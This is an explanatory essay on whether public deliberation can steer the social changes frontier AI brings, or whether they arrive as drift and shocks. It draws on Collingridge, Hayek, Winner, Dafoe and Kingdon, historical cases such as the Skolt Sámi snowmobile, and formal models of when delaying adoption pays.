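# Can democratic deliberation shape the social changes AI brings, or will they arrive as unplanned shocks?

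## What counts as a planned change, a consented change and a shock

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may reorganise work, education, security and government within years. Political theorists and scholars of technology have long disagreed about whether a society can choose the terms of such a change beforehand or mostly reacts afterwards. Choosing beforehand would require prior deliberation, meaning public discussion of reasons and options, held before a technology is in wide use, to inform a decision about it. People who agree on little else in AI policy ask for something like this. A statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything) until there is "strong public buy-in", among other conditions. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies,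 argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress, partly to leave time for public deliberation.

The systems at issue are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The same general-purpose model can write software, summarise a court judgment or plan an experiment. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years.

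Programming is one area among many. Some experts expect millions of people to lose their jobs to AI. Amodei hopes for cures to most major diseases within five to ten years, and fears cyberattacks, bioterrorism and the loss of control over AI systems. Schools must work out what pupils should still learn to do without AI. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, lists elections, citizen deliberation, public services and social cohesion among the things AI affects, so AI may alter the procedures the public would use to make decisions about it.

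Two small communities, each offered a useful machine, show why it matters how a choice comes about. The Skolt Sámi of Sevettijärvi in northern Finland herded reindeer with skis and dogsleds until the 1960s, when they took up the snowmobile. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) recounts what happened, drawing on a study by the anthropologist Pertti Pelto. A schoolteacher brought the first machine for fishing trips. Herders found that snowmobiles let them finish the annual roundup in a single operation, and they gave up the winter herding that had kept the reindeer tame. The reindeer went wild, and their fertility fell, possibly because the mechanised chases strained pregnant females. Families who could not afford to buy and run a snowmobile sold their stock and left herding, and a highly egalitarian society very quickly became hierarchical. The Skolts had chosen to use snowmobiles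 without choosing any of these consequences.

The Amish, a religious community in North America, decided how to use the telephone as a community, whereas the Skolts made their decision herder by herder. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *Technological Somnambulism*, a teaching text from the University of Texas, the Amish put one telephone in the centre of the community for emergencies, yet they are among the fastest adopters of solar power, which suits their values. The text is short, and the Amish share a way of life that no modern nation can match. Still, being a small and close community did not protect the Skolts.

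A law firm that installs an AI model to draft contracts is in the same position as the Skolt herder. It decides how to draft its own contracts, but not whether the next generation of lawyers will have anywhere to learn the trade. If AI changes society mostly through individual decisions like this one, there may never be a moment when the public considers their wider effects.

### Planning and consent

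A planned change is a social change whose main features some authority intended and organised in advance. A consented change is one that the people affected, or representatives answerable to them, decided to accept when they could have refused. A change can be planned without consent. For example, a ministry can schedule the replacement of clerks with software over ten years, fund their retraining and meet every deadline without ever asking clerks or voters whether they agree. A parliament can also consent to a change that nobody has organised, by voting after open debate to let hospitals buy diagnostic software as they please.

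In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Kris Rose, a former policy official at Meta, repeats a colleague's question: "What if AI happened with people, not to them?" The question is about consent, so better planning alone would not answer it.

People can also consent to something they misjudge. Voters may approve the hospital software because they expect shorter queues, and find ten years later that few young doctors can read a scan. They consented, since they could have refused, but only to the change as they understood it. Gutmann and Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, distinguish such mistakes from deception when they discuss the reasons the US government gave for invading Iraq in 2003. They argue that a government's justification comes into question if its main reason proves false, and that its respect for citizens does too if the reason was deceptive.

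An unplanned shock is a large social change that nobody with public authority chose and that arrives faster than institutions can adjust. Drift is a large change that builds up from many small decisions, none of which was a decision about the whole. It may take decades, or it may end in a shock, as it did for the Skolts. Winner uses "technological drift" for much the same condition, in which people apply many technologies for narrow reasons and the technologies interact in ways no person or institution anticipated. Ignorance is only part of the cause. Winner points out that anyone could have foreseen the rising noise of cities, and limited it, before it harmed people's health. "Unintended consequences are not not intended," Winner writes, meaning that the original plan seldom contained anything to prevent them.

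### How a choice closes

Drift becomes hard to reverse at lock-in, the point after which investment, habits and interests make a technology very difficult to redirect. Railway gauge, whose history Puffert tells in *Path Dependence*, is a standard example. The engineer George Stephenson took his track width, 4 feet 8½ inches, from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, yet more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's. It persists because wheels and track must fit each other, each line gains by matching its neighbours, and the equipment is too durable and expensive to replace all at once. Something similar happened to the Skolts' reindeer herding. Once the herds had gone wild, only organised groups on snowmobiles could corral them, so a family that preferred the old way could no longer simply return to it.

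The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how sensible individual choices can produce this result in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In one version of the model, technique A is worth 10 to its first adopter, and its value rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. Technique B is worth 4 at first, and its value rises by 3 for every ten. The first person chooses A because 10 is more than 4. Everyone after that does the same, because B has no users and is still worth only 4. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19, but B would be worth 31 if those people had adopted it instead.

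Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people who can foresee these payoffs and coordinate need not end up with A. The owner of B could sell below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert replies that foresight is often poor for new, unproven products, which are the cases of interest. In terms of this dispute, prior deliberation is a public attempt to supply the foresight and coordination that separate adopters lack.

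### The four tests

We can compare cases by asking four questions. Did anyone foresee the main effects? Did the public make a choice before lock-in? Did that choice bind the people building the technology? Did it change the outcome?

A case can pass some of the four tests and fail others, because each depends on different people doing different things at different times. Foresight and timing can also conflict, a problem David Collingridge described in the 1980s and others now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its effects are unknown, whereas "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, review that work and its influence on "responsible innovation", a movement in research policy that asks innovators to anticipate effects, listen to outsiders,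 reflect on their own purposes and respond to what they learn. Those aims describe how a process should run, while the four tests also cover its results. This difference matters because, according to a criticism Genus and Stirling report, public engagement has stayed marginal while the key commitments are made elsewhere, often earlier.

Real discussion can also make no difference to the outcome. Congress and the United Nations argued for months over going to war in Iraq, but Gutmann and Thompson think that probably no amount of deliberation would have prevented it.

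In an invented town, the council must decide whether to introduce driverless buses. In spring it publishes forecasts that 120 drivers would lose their jobs and that the town could afford a night service. Residents discuss the plan over several weekends and vote in June, before the town has bought any vehicles. They accept the buses on condition that a member of staff rides on every service after nine in the evening. The council writes this condition into the operator's licence, and the operator complies. The residents foresaw the main effects, chose in time and bound the operator. But if the operator's insurer would have demanded night staff anyway, the vote did not change the outcome, and the case fails on effect.

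With different details, the example would fail other conditions. If the new buses carry so many shoppers to the next town that the high street empties, and nobody expected this, the residents made a timely and binding choice without foreseeing a main effect. If the council holds the vote after it has sold the old fleet and the drivers have found other work, the choice comes after lock-in. If the condition appears only in a resolution that the operator may ignore, it is not binding.

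The test of effect is the hardest to apply, since it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the choice. The best substitute is often a similar place that didn't make that choice.

### What deliberation adds to voting and lobbying

Elections and pressure groups already give people some influence over technology. But lobbying works for those who know in time that they have something to lose. The town's bus drivers can organise, while the teenagers who would have become drivers in ten years do not yet know that they share an interest. Winner argues that when technology changes fast, such groups often form too late to ask for anything but compensation or a different division of the gains.

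*Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) sets out voting's own limits. The case for majority rule is strong when there are only two options. It is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats voters alike and options alike, and responds positively to changes in the votes. It also satisfies the most people, but this maximises their total benefit only if everyone has an equal stake. A bus driver, for example, has more at stake in a vote on the buses than someone who cycles to work.

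With three options, majority rule can fail to produce a winner. Suppose a third of the town ranks human drivers first, buses with night staff second and fully driverless buses last. Another third ranks night staff first, fully driverless buses second and human drivers last. The final third ranks fully driverless buses first, human drivers second and night staff last, because it considers night staff a waste of money. Two thirds then prefer human drivers to night staff, two thirds prefer night staff to fully driverless buses, and two thirds prefer fully driverless buses to human drivers. Since every option loses to one of the others, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

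List's working definition of deliberation is a procedure that promotes "substantive, balanced, and civil discussion", typically before a collective decision. Deliberation can change how people rank the options, so it may resolve some of these deadlocks. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public, usually 130 to 350 people, before and after a weekend of discussion based on balanced information. Participants tend to learn and some change their minds, but they do not normally end up unanimous, so they still need a vote to reach a decision.

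Gutmann and Thompson argue that citizens and their representatives must give one another reasons that the other side can understand. Deliberation must also lead to a decision that binds for a time but stays open to later challenge. Deliberation on technical subjects can meet these requirements if experts explain the basis of their conclusions and citizens have some independent grounds for trusting them. Lock-in especially threatens the requirement that decisions stay open to challenge, because the right to reopen a decision is worth little once reversing it has become impractical.

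People can have equal votes without having an equal part in such a discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the formal equality of one person, one vote from substantive equality in the deliberation before the vote. Substantive equality is harder to achieve when a few companies hold most of the expertise.

### Who counts as the public

The bus town can ask its residents, but the people frontier AI affects don't all live in one place, because a model that one company trains in one country can reach users in most others soon after its release. One democratic principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces it back to a maxim of Roman law that what touches all needs the approval of all. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, compares it with two rivals, one that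 gives a say to everyone who is subject to the decision and another that gives it to people who share a nation or culture. Taken seriously, the affected and subject principles both push democracy towards including the whole world.

Valentini rejects all three as general rules. A rejected suitor has no vote on whom someone else marries, however much it hurts, and pupils need not help to set their own exam. Valentini, an Italian who lived in Britain in 2016, had no vote in the Brexit referendum or in that year's US presidential election. Exclusion from the British vote seemed the greater wrong, even though the American result seemed likely to affect her more. Her reasons are that Britain could easily have included long-term residents from the European Union, and that they had moved there on terms that one side was now changing. These are one philosopher's provisional intuitions, but they support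 her conclusion that who should have a say depends on the values at stake and on what is feasible.

On that reasoning, no government has a duty to hold a global vote on AI if nobody could organise one. It would still have to weigh the interests of people abroad, which Valentini holds decision makers should do almost everywhere, whether or not those people get a vote. People not yet born raise a further difficulty. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, mentions that proxies could represent them, but leaves the problem aside.

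Much of the choice now lies with a much smaller group. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of AI's builders and of the societies that govern it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. A law from the US Congress would give American voters and their representatives a say. People in India would not have consented to it, so anyone who claims that "the public" chose needs to specify which public.

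### The evidence and its weaknesses

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether public choice can shape a change of this size.

- Theoretical arguments show what could help or hinder such a choice, but not how often it succeeds.
- Formal models state exact conditions for waiting or racing, and their answers depend on payoffs that the modeller has assumed.
- Historical cases follow a change from the first warnings to the outcome, but writers tend to pick the memorable ones, and nobody can rerun them with a different decision.
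- Measurements across many technologies reduce that bias at the price of averaging over very unlike things, and AI may resemble none of them.
- Surveys reach large numbers of people, many of whom have thought little about the question before answering it.
- Deliberation experiments show what people think after learning and arguing, though the rest of the population has not gone through the same process.
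- Records of what governments and companies did with citizens' advice can mislead, because officials may adopt the recommendations they already favoured.
- The record of AI policy is the most direct evidence and also the shortest, with many of its rules too new to have shown their effects.

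## Theoretical arguments for and against steering technology in advance

Writers who doubt that a public can steer technology in advance disagree about why. David Collingridge and Friedrich Hayek pointed to missing knowledge, Langdon Winner to inattention, Allan Dafoe to competition between groups, and William Scheuerman and Hartmut Rosa to the slowness of parliaments. The reason matters because a forum that gets people to pay attention to a technology does not reduce competition between groups.

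### Early ignorance and late entrenchment

Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, based his dilemma on two premises in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The first is that a technology's social effects depend on how people come to use it, so nobody can know much about them until it is widely used. The second is that wide use locks the technology in, making it hard to change. If both are true, a society learns what it needs to know to steer a technology only as it loses the power to do so.

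According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought that competition and dogmatic experts, as well as lock-in, make technology hard to steer. Firms or countries that race to improve one design stop exploring others. In the 1930s Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead, so dominated the field that his findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

Edward Parson, an environmental lawyer, writes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and shared. People who suspect a harm therefore face opponents who already know what they would lose. Uncertainty also helps those opponents. Parson cites work on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that when nobody knows the sustainable catch, political pressure favours the optimistic guess.

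Parson also gives the best reply to Collingridge. Taken literally, the dilemma makes control impossible, yet industrial democracies have reduced many technological risks. Parson argues that they could do so because knowledge and control vary from case to case. A new factory process may emit a familiar pollutant, since "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements", so regulators can foresee the harm even though the process is new. In civil aviation, nobody can fully calculate how a rare failure might unfold, but a limited number of competent organisations run standardised aircraft, and strict safety faces no real political opposition. Engineers can therefore build in several layers of protection without knowing which one they will need.

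Control was even stronger over two particle accelerators, at Brookhaven in New York and at CERN near Geneva. A few experts feared that collisions in them might destroy the Earth. Only these two machines could run the experiments, and both were still under construction, so scientists had time to assess the danger first. Parson concedes that the good outcome may have been luck, because nobody could reliably quantify the risk.

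Parson lists AI among the technologies for which knowledge and control are both weak. The term covers very different capabilities, their risks depend on how people use them, and a rule for AI as a whole may restrict harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. But some effects of AI are much easier to foresee than others. An energy regulator can estimate how much electricity a data centre will use before it is built, but it is far harder to estimate how the legal profession will change when firms stop giving junior lawyers contracts to draft.

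### Knowledge that no planner holds

Hayek, an Austrian economist, gave a more general reason for doubt in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which ship has spare room. Millions of people each hold a fragment of this knowledge. It changes daily, and statistics capture little of it, so no central authority could gather it before it went out of date. Prices help people coordinate without such an authority. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without having to learn why. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the people who know the circumstances.

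He was arguing against the central planning of economies, but his argument also applies to technology. No ministry can foresee what nurses and farmers will do with a general-purpose AI model, so a detailed plan for its use would rule out good ideas that nobody has had yet. Advocates of "permissionless innovation" start from a similar presumption. *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson, 2015) attributes the phrase to Vinton Cerf of Google and its fullest defence to Adam Thierer, a researcher at a free-market think tank. Thierer would allow experiments with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and would deal with any problems later. This approach assumes that problems will stay fixable, which Collingridge denied.

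Prices also leave out some losses. When a Skolt family lost its herd, the price of a snowmobile did not reflect that loss. Hayek accepted the general point in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he recognised that factory owners do not bear all the harm their smoke causes and allowed laws that limit working hours or ban poisonous substances. His argument is strong against detailed plans but much weaker against general rules that a government announces beforehand.

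Deliberation also collects scattered knowledge. In the invented town with driverless buses, the drivers know which stops feel unsafe to passengers after 9 p.m., which no market price would reveal. But a few weekends of meetings will gather less knowledge than a market does, and only from the people who attend.

### Drift and sleepwalking

Winner concludes from his account of drift in *Autonomous Technology* that "choice" is the wrong word for the result, even if each step was voluntary. His example is a badly built supertanker that breaks up and covers beaches in oil. The shipowner Aristotle Onassis chose to build a fleet of supertankers, and engineers chose the design. Other people never chose the ships, the company or the political conditions under which the ships sail, and Winner writes that "we do not remember having been consulted."

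Winner also follows Karl Marx in arguing that technologies change what people need. Someone who once needed a good pair of sandals comes to need a car. This weakens any consent people give afterwards, because they judge the technology by preferences it helped to form.

In a later book, *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), Winner put more weight on inattention, writing that "we so willingly sleepwalk" through the remaking of everyday life (quoted in Hess 2015, *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*). Dotson adds that believing technological change is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. Citizens who think technology advances by its own logic ask their government only to help them adapt, so nobody tries to steer it and its advance looks inevitable. In the United States in the mid-twentieth century, powerful advocates of "agribusiness" presented centralised industrial farming as the next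 stage of progress, which discouraged debate about its drawbacks.

Hess replies that changing people's minds would not be enough. Large corporations and conservative donors worked to spread the idea that government should leave industry alone, and citizens who want a different approach need allies of comparable strength, such as trade unions or rival industries. If Hess is right, people may be sleepwalking partly because they have little reason to follow decisions they cannot influence.

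Unsteered technological change may also do more good than harm. Rob Wiblin took this view in a 2025 interview with Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. His impression was that critics sometimes exaggerate the side effects of technology, and that these have become smaller with each generation. Even if that is true on average, it is weak evidence about an unusually powerful technology. People also may not have consented to a change, even if it turns out well.

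### Competition that overrides preference

Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues that people may pay full attention, know what they want and still not get it. Some historians had said that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe's answer, which he repeats in the 80,000 Hours interview, is that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". If many groups refuse a technology they dislike, but one adopts it and grows richer or stronger as a result, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Over long periods, only the ways of living that competition rewards survive.

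A group can feel this pressure without losing a war, because it can anticipate the loss, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes.

Dafoe's main evidence comes from Japan. As he tells it, the Tokugawa shoguns brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until the skill died out. The policy lasted about 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and demonstrated his cannon. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Some historians dispute how far guns had disappeared, and Dafoe chose the case because it is unusually clear-cut. The case still supports the narrower claim that Japan could refuse a technology for as long as the sea and the indifference of stronger powers protected it.

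People can make rivalry more or less intense, however, so the mechanism is not equally strong everywhere. Dafoe grants that military competition has declined in the modern era, and argues that a well-coordinated humanity could use AI prudently even if it had only partly solved the problem of controlling AI. Whether rivals will hold back together depends on what each stands to gain. Competition also selects only for features that bring an advantage. It might push every army to use AI for logistics without settling whether ten-year-olds should use it at school.

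Dafoe suspects that many claims about path dependence are overstated, which would weaken the lesson of Arthur's model of lock-in. Some technologies won because they were cheaper or worked better. The basic methods for training neural networks, the programs behind today's AI, existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. If they hadn't, someone would probably have found them once computing became cheap. If this pattern is common, an early public choice can more easily change when a technology arrives than what form it eventually takes.

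A delay can still be valuable if people use it to prepare safeguards. Dafoe points out that someone could have invented the seat belt before the car. But to develop one technology before another, people must find two workable paths and foresee where each leads, and Dafoe considers both tasks very hard.

### Parliaments and speed

In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), Scheuerman, an American political theorist, argues that under liberal constitutions, courts judge past events, executives respond to present ones, and legislatures deliberate slowly about rules for the future. This arrangement works well when a good law stays relevant for decades. When the economy and technology change quickly, statutes go out of date sooner, and power moves to the executive because it can act at once.

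Rosa, a German sociologist, makes a related argument in *Social Acceleration*, first published in German in 2005. Democratic decisions take longer as societies become more diverse and their problems more complex, while markets and technologies leave less time to decide. Politics falls behind the changes it is supposed to govern and ends up reacting to them.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, apply this concern to AI as the "pacing problem", in which laws that take years to enact struggle to keep up with innovation. The European Union has responded by regulating uses and effects in general language, so that a law does not depend on one technical design. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts in 2024, only a few of them from industry. The experts broadly agreed that a law's durability would depend more on its enforcement than on its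 scope or technical details. They thought greater citizen participation was desirable but less likely to happen.

A legislature can write general rules that cover future technology, as a speed limit applies to cars nobody has designed yet, so it doesn't have to keep pace with every new product. It can also delegate detailed decisions to an agency, though this brings about part of what Scheuerman feared. Parson recommends giving expert bodies more authority to tighten and loosen rules as knowledge grows, but admits that this would move power from democratic processes to technocratic ones.

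A trigger rule is a measure agreed in advance that takes effect when a stated event occurs or a threshold is crossed. It leaves more of the decision with elected representatives, who can debate it at their own speed, and it can then operate quickly. But it covers only events that someone anticipated.

### Groups that shape a design

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, sociologists of technology, offered a more hopeful view in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). Their best-known case is the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycles of the 1870s because they were fast and daring, while many women and older men thought them dangerous. Inventors first offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists did not consider vibration a problem, and they mocked the tyre until it won races.

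The argument is that several bicycle designs were workable and groups disagreed about what made a bicycle good, so the winning design depended on which groups had influence. A different set of groups could have produced a different machine. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to involve more people early in the design of a technology.

Winner objected in 1993 that studies of this kind follow the groups that took part and overlook people who never had a say. Genus and Stirling found a similar gap in the work of Collingridge, who noticed when affected people were missing but did not explain how to identify them in advance or give them influence.

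Dafoe replies in the 80,000 Hours interview that what scholars find depends on the scale they study. Those who study an invention closely tend to find people making decisions, while those who study centuries tend to find trends that no decision explains. He compares them to people studying waves, who see the effects of wind and stones if they look at ripples, and the influence of the Moon if they record sea levels all over the world. Both groups of scholars can be right. For example, cyclists may have settled the shape of the bicycle without having much control over whether fast, cheap personal transport would arrive.

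### Keeping technology correctable

Collingridge still saw a way to steer technology despite his dilemma. Since people will make mistakes about technology, he argued, they should prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct. Genus and Stirling explain his idea of "control cost", the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be wrong. If nobody knows this cost in advance, it is safer to choose options with low fixed costs, so that less is lost if they fail. Many small units are also easier to change than a few large ones. Collingridge found the opposite in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, which all needed long preparation, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure.

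Electricity planning showed how an inflexible system can seem to justify itself. Planners feared shortages, so they built enough capacity to meet generous forecasts of demand. Consumers then used more electricity because it was plentiful, which made the forecasts look accurate. Collingridge called this a "hedging circle".

Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money. A tax office that introduces AI could keep a tenth of its clerks working by hand so that they can train others if the software fails, but their wages would look wasteful in every year without a failure. A private firm that did the same might lose business to a rival that didn't, which is a small-scale example of the competitive pressure Dafoe describes. Firms may therefore keep their use of AI correctable only if a rule requires all of them to.

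Collingridge's remedy draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who defended "piecemeal social engineering" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Reformers are bound to make mistakes, and they can learn from a mistake only if they can trace the bad result to its cause. Sweeping reforms change too much at once for them to do this. Popper concluded that governments should make limited changes, watch the results and correct their mistakes.

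The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar position in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He thought policy works best through small changes to the status quo, while the affected groups keep adjusting to one another and catch mistakes that a central planner would miss. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge went further and wanted each group to have a veto.

Yehezkel Dror answered Lindblom in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964), arguing that small steps are enough only when existing policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of dealing with them change slowly. Rapid progress in AI would violate the last two conditions.

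Harms are harder to correct when a technology spreads quickly. Suppose a harm takes three years to become visible and parliament needs two more to correct it. If use of the technology grows by 10 per cent a year, it will be about 1.6 times as large when the correction arrives. If use doubles every year, it will be 32 times as large, with correspondingly more investment and habit to undo. Genus and Stirling see the same difficulty with climate change. They reply that small steps can add up to a transformation, but concede that the tension remains. Because incrementalists need time to notice and correct errors, they have a reason to favour pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance.

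### Crises and the ideas "lying around"

Steering in advance and reacting afterwards can also be parts of one process. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that what people do then depends on the ideas that are "lying around". He saw it as his task to keep alternatives available until events made them politically possible.

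John Kingdon, a political scientist, developed a fuller theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), from a study of health and transport policy in Washington. Problems gain and lose officials' attention. Specialists work on proposals for years, often without a particular problem in mind. Elections and shifts in the public mood happen independently of both. Occasionally a disaster or a change of government lets advocates link a problem to a proposal that politicians are ready to support. Kingdon calls this opportunity a policy window. It soon closes, so there is rarely time to develop a good proposal after it opens.

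Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* examines which warnings about a technology lead to constructive action. One of its examples is "AI could wipe out the working class", a video lecture that US senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025. In Kingdon's terms, the lecture draws attention to a problem, but legislation would also require a workable proposal and a favourable political moment.

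On this view, prior deliberation can be useful even if nobody acts on it at first, because it improves the proposals available later. Dafoe makes a similar argument about individuals. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says that much in historical crises has depended on the ideas decision-makers brought with them. This was one reason he joined an AI company, where he could advise the people likely to be making decisions in a future crisis.

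But well-funded groups can prepare more ideas than anyone else. In *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), the journalist Naomi Klein argues that governments have used crises to push through free-market policies that voters would otherwise have resisted. Citizens who have deliberated beforehand can at least offer their own plan, with evidence that informed people supported it, but they cannot make officials adopt it. The crisis may also come after the technology is locked in, when the best plan has become too expensive. And the theory applies only if people notice the damage, as Karl Polanyi thought nineteenth-century societies had noticed the damage done by markets.

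### A change without an alarm

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how AI might transform society without any such moment. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI could replace people in these roles through many small substitutions, each sensible for whoever makes it. As institutions came to need people less, people would lose wages, bargaining power and political influence.

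The losses could reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend some of their wealth on lobbying, and citizens with less influence find it harder to tax or regulate those companies. People might eventually be unable to recover control, even though no AI system had rebelled and no official had chosen this outcome. The change would be pure drift, with no single event to open a policy window.

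Political scientists have made a comparable argument about oil states, whose governments can live on oil revenue and so have less need to satisfy taxpayers, though the strength of this effect is disputed. Pensioners in rich democracies are a counterexample to the claim that institutions look after people only as long as their work is needed. Most have stopped working, but governments treat them comparatively well because they vote. Much therefore depends on whether voting would still influence governments in a country where most adults had no economic leverage, a situation with no close precedent.

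People might also see the process coming. Statistical offices already publish the share of national income that goes to workers, and treasuries know how much of their revenue comes from taxes on wages. A legislature could pass a rule requiring a public decision if either figure fell below an agreed level, even if the change was too gradual to cause alarm. Legislators would have to adopt the rule while voters still had the influence to demand it, and legislators might hesitate if rival countries had no such rule.

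### What the historical cases should show

Someone who accepts one of these accounts should expect to find particular things in the history of technology, and should be surprised by others.

| Account | What past cases should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Collingridge's dilemma | Early warnings too vague to act on, then costly controls once the harm was plain | A public that foresaw the main effects of a very new technology and bound its builders in time |
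| Hayek on scattered knowledge | Detailed plans that missed important local uses and costs | A detailed central plan that anticipated most of them |
| Winner's drift | Many decisions about parts of the change and none about the whole | A public debate on the whole change before it began |
| Dafoe's competition | Restraint that ended when a stronger rival appeared | Restraint that lasted although a rival gained a clear advantage |
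| Scheuerman and Rosa on speed | Late statutes, with executives or agencies filling the gap | A legislature that settled the terms early for a fast-moving technology |
| Pinch and Bijker on social shaping | Designs that changed when new groups gained influence | The same design everywhere, whichever groups took part |
| Correctable steps | Better results from small, reversible trials than from large commitments | Large, irreversible commitments that did just as well |
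| Kingdon and Friedman on crises | Laws that followed a crisis but drew on older proposals | Major laws that passed in calm times, or that officials improvised in a crisis |
| Kulveit and colleagues on gradual change | The weakest responses to slow changes without a dramatic event | A prompt and effective response to such a change |

Several of these accounts could explain a late law equally well, so the reasons for the delay matter more than its length. If officials lacked evidence of harm, Collingridge's explanation fits best, and earlier research might have helped. If the evidence existed but nobody had the job of considering it, the case looks more like Winner's drift. If a bill spent years in committee, the delay supports Scheuerman and Rosa's account. And if ministers had the evidence and a bill but feared that a rival country would pull ahead, better public deliberation at home would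 have changed little without an agreement with that rival.

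## Formal models of when to wait and when rivals will wait together

Economists and game theorists have built models to help work out whether a delay is worthwhile and whether rivals could agree to one. These models can show what someone must believe to favour waiting, but not how dangerous AI is.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new technology. If the technology is benign, it is worth V. With probability p it is harmful, in which case it costs L and nobody can undo the damage. Allowing it now is worth, on average:

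(1 − p)V − pL

The government could instead wait a year. The delay multiplies every later payoff by d, a number slightly below 1, because people prefer to have benefits sooner. If the technology is harmful, researchers discover this during the year with probability q, and the government bans it and neither gains nor loses. If they discover nothing, the government allows it. Waiting is therefore worth:

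d[(1 − p)V − p(1 − q)L]

A little algebra shows that waiting beats allowing the technology now when:

pL[1 − d(1 − q)] > (1 − p)(1 − d)V

The left side is the expected harm that waiting prevents or postpones, and the right side is the benefit lost to delay. If V is 100, p is 0.1 and d is 0.95, the lost benefit is 4.5.

| Chance that a year of research exposes a harmful technology (q) | Waiting is better if the loss (L) exceeds |
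|---|---|
| 1 | 45 |
| 0.2 | about 188 |
| 0 | 900 |

If research can reveal nothing, waiting a year is never the best choice. When the loss is 900, the expected harm and the expected benefit are both 90. If the loss is larger, the government should never allow the technology, and if it is smaller, the government should allow it today.

Delay is therefore useful mainly when people can learn something without deploying the technology. Testers can check whether an AI model would help someone build a weapon before the company releases it, but they can't find out in a laboratory how ten years of using it would affect a generation of pupils. For effects like this, q is close to zero, which is the first half of the Collingridge dilemma.

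Findings also have to arrive while there is still time to decide. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, draws on real-options theory, which treats the right to wait as an asset. That right is valuable only if its holder can still refuse after waiting, so findings are of little use once the choice is locked in.

The same model includes a pilot as an alternative to waiting or deploying. A firm pays a small cost to try the technology, and deploys it fully only if the trial goes well. A government could similarly pilot diagnostic software in two hospitals. It would learn how often the software misreads a scan, but probably not how doctors' training would change once every hospital used it.

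### How fast a whole economy should adopt

Industries can adopt a general-purpose technology one after another rather than all at once. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy whose sectors can each switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely. In the model, the best policy is to start with the sectors where misuse would do the least damage and to speed up adoption as confidence grows.

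Their most surprising result is that faster improvement in a technology may be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This happens when the potential damage in a sector exceeds what the sector produces with the new technology. One reason is that damage grows with capability, as when a better text generator writes more convincing disinformation. The other is that when output grows quickly, most of its value lies far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses little of it.

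In the worked example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, on average after 20 years, and half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back to the old one. Twenty years without a disaster would reduce that chance to about 8 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent a year.

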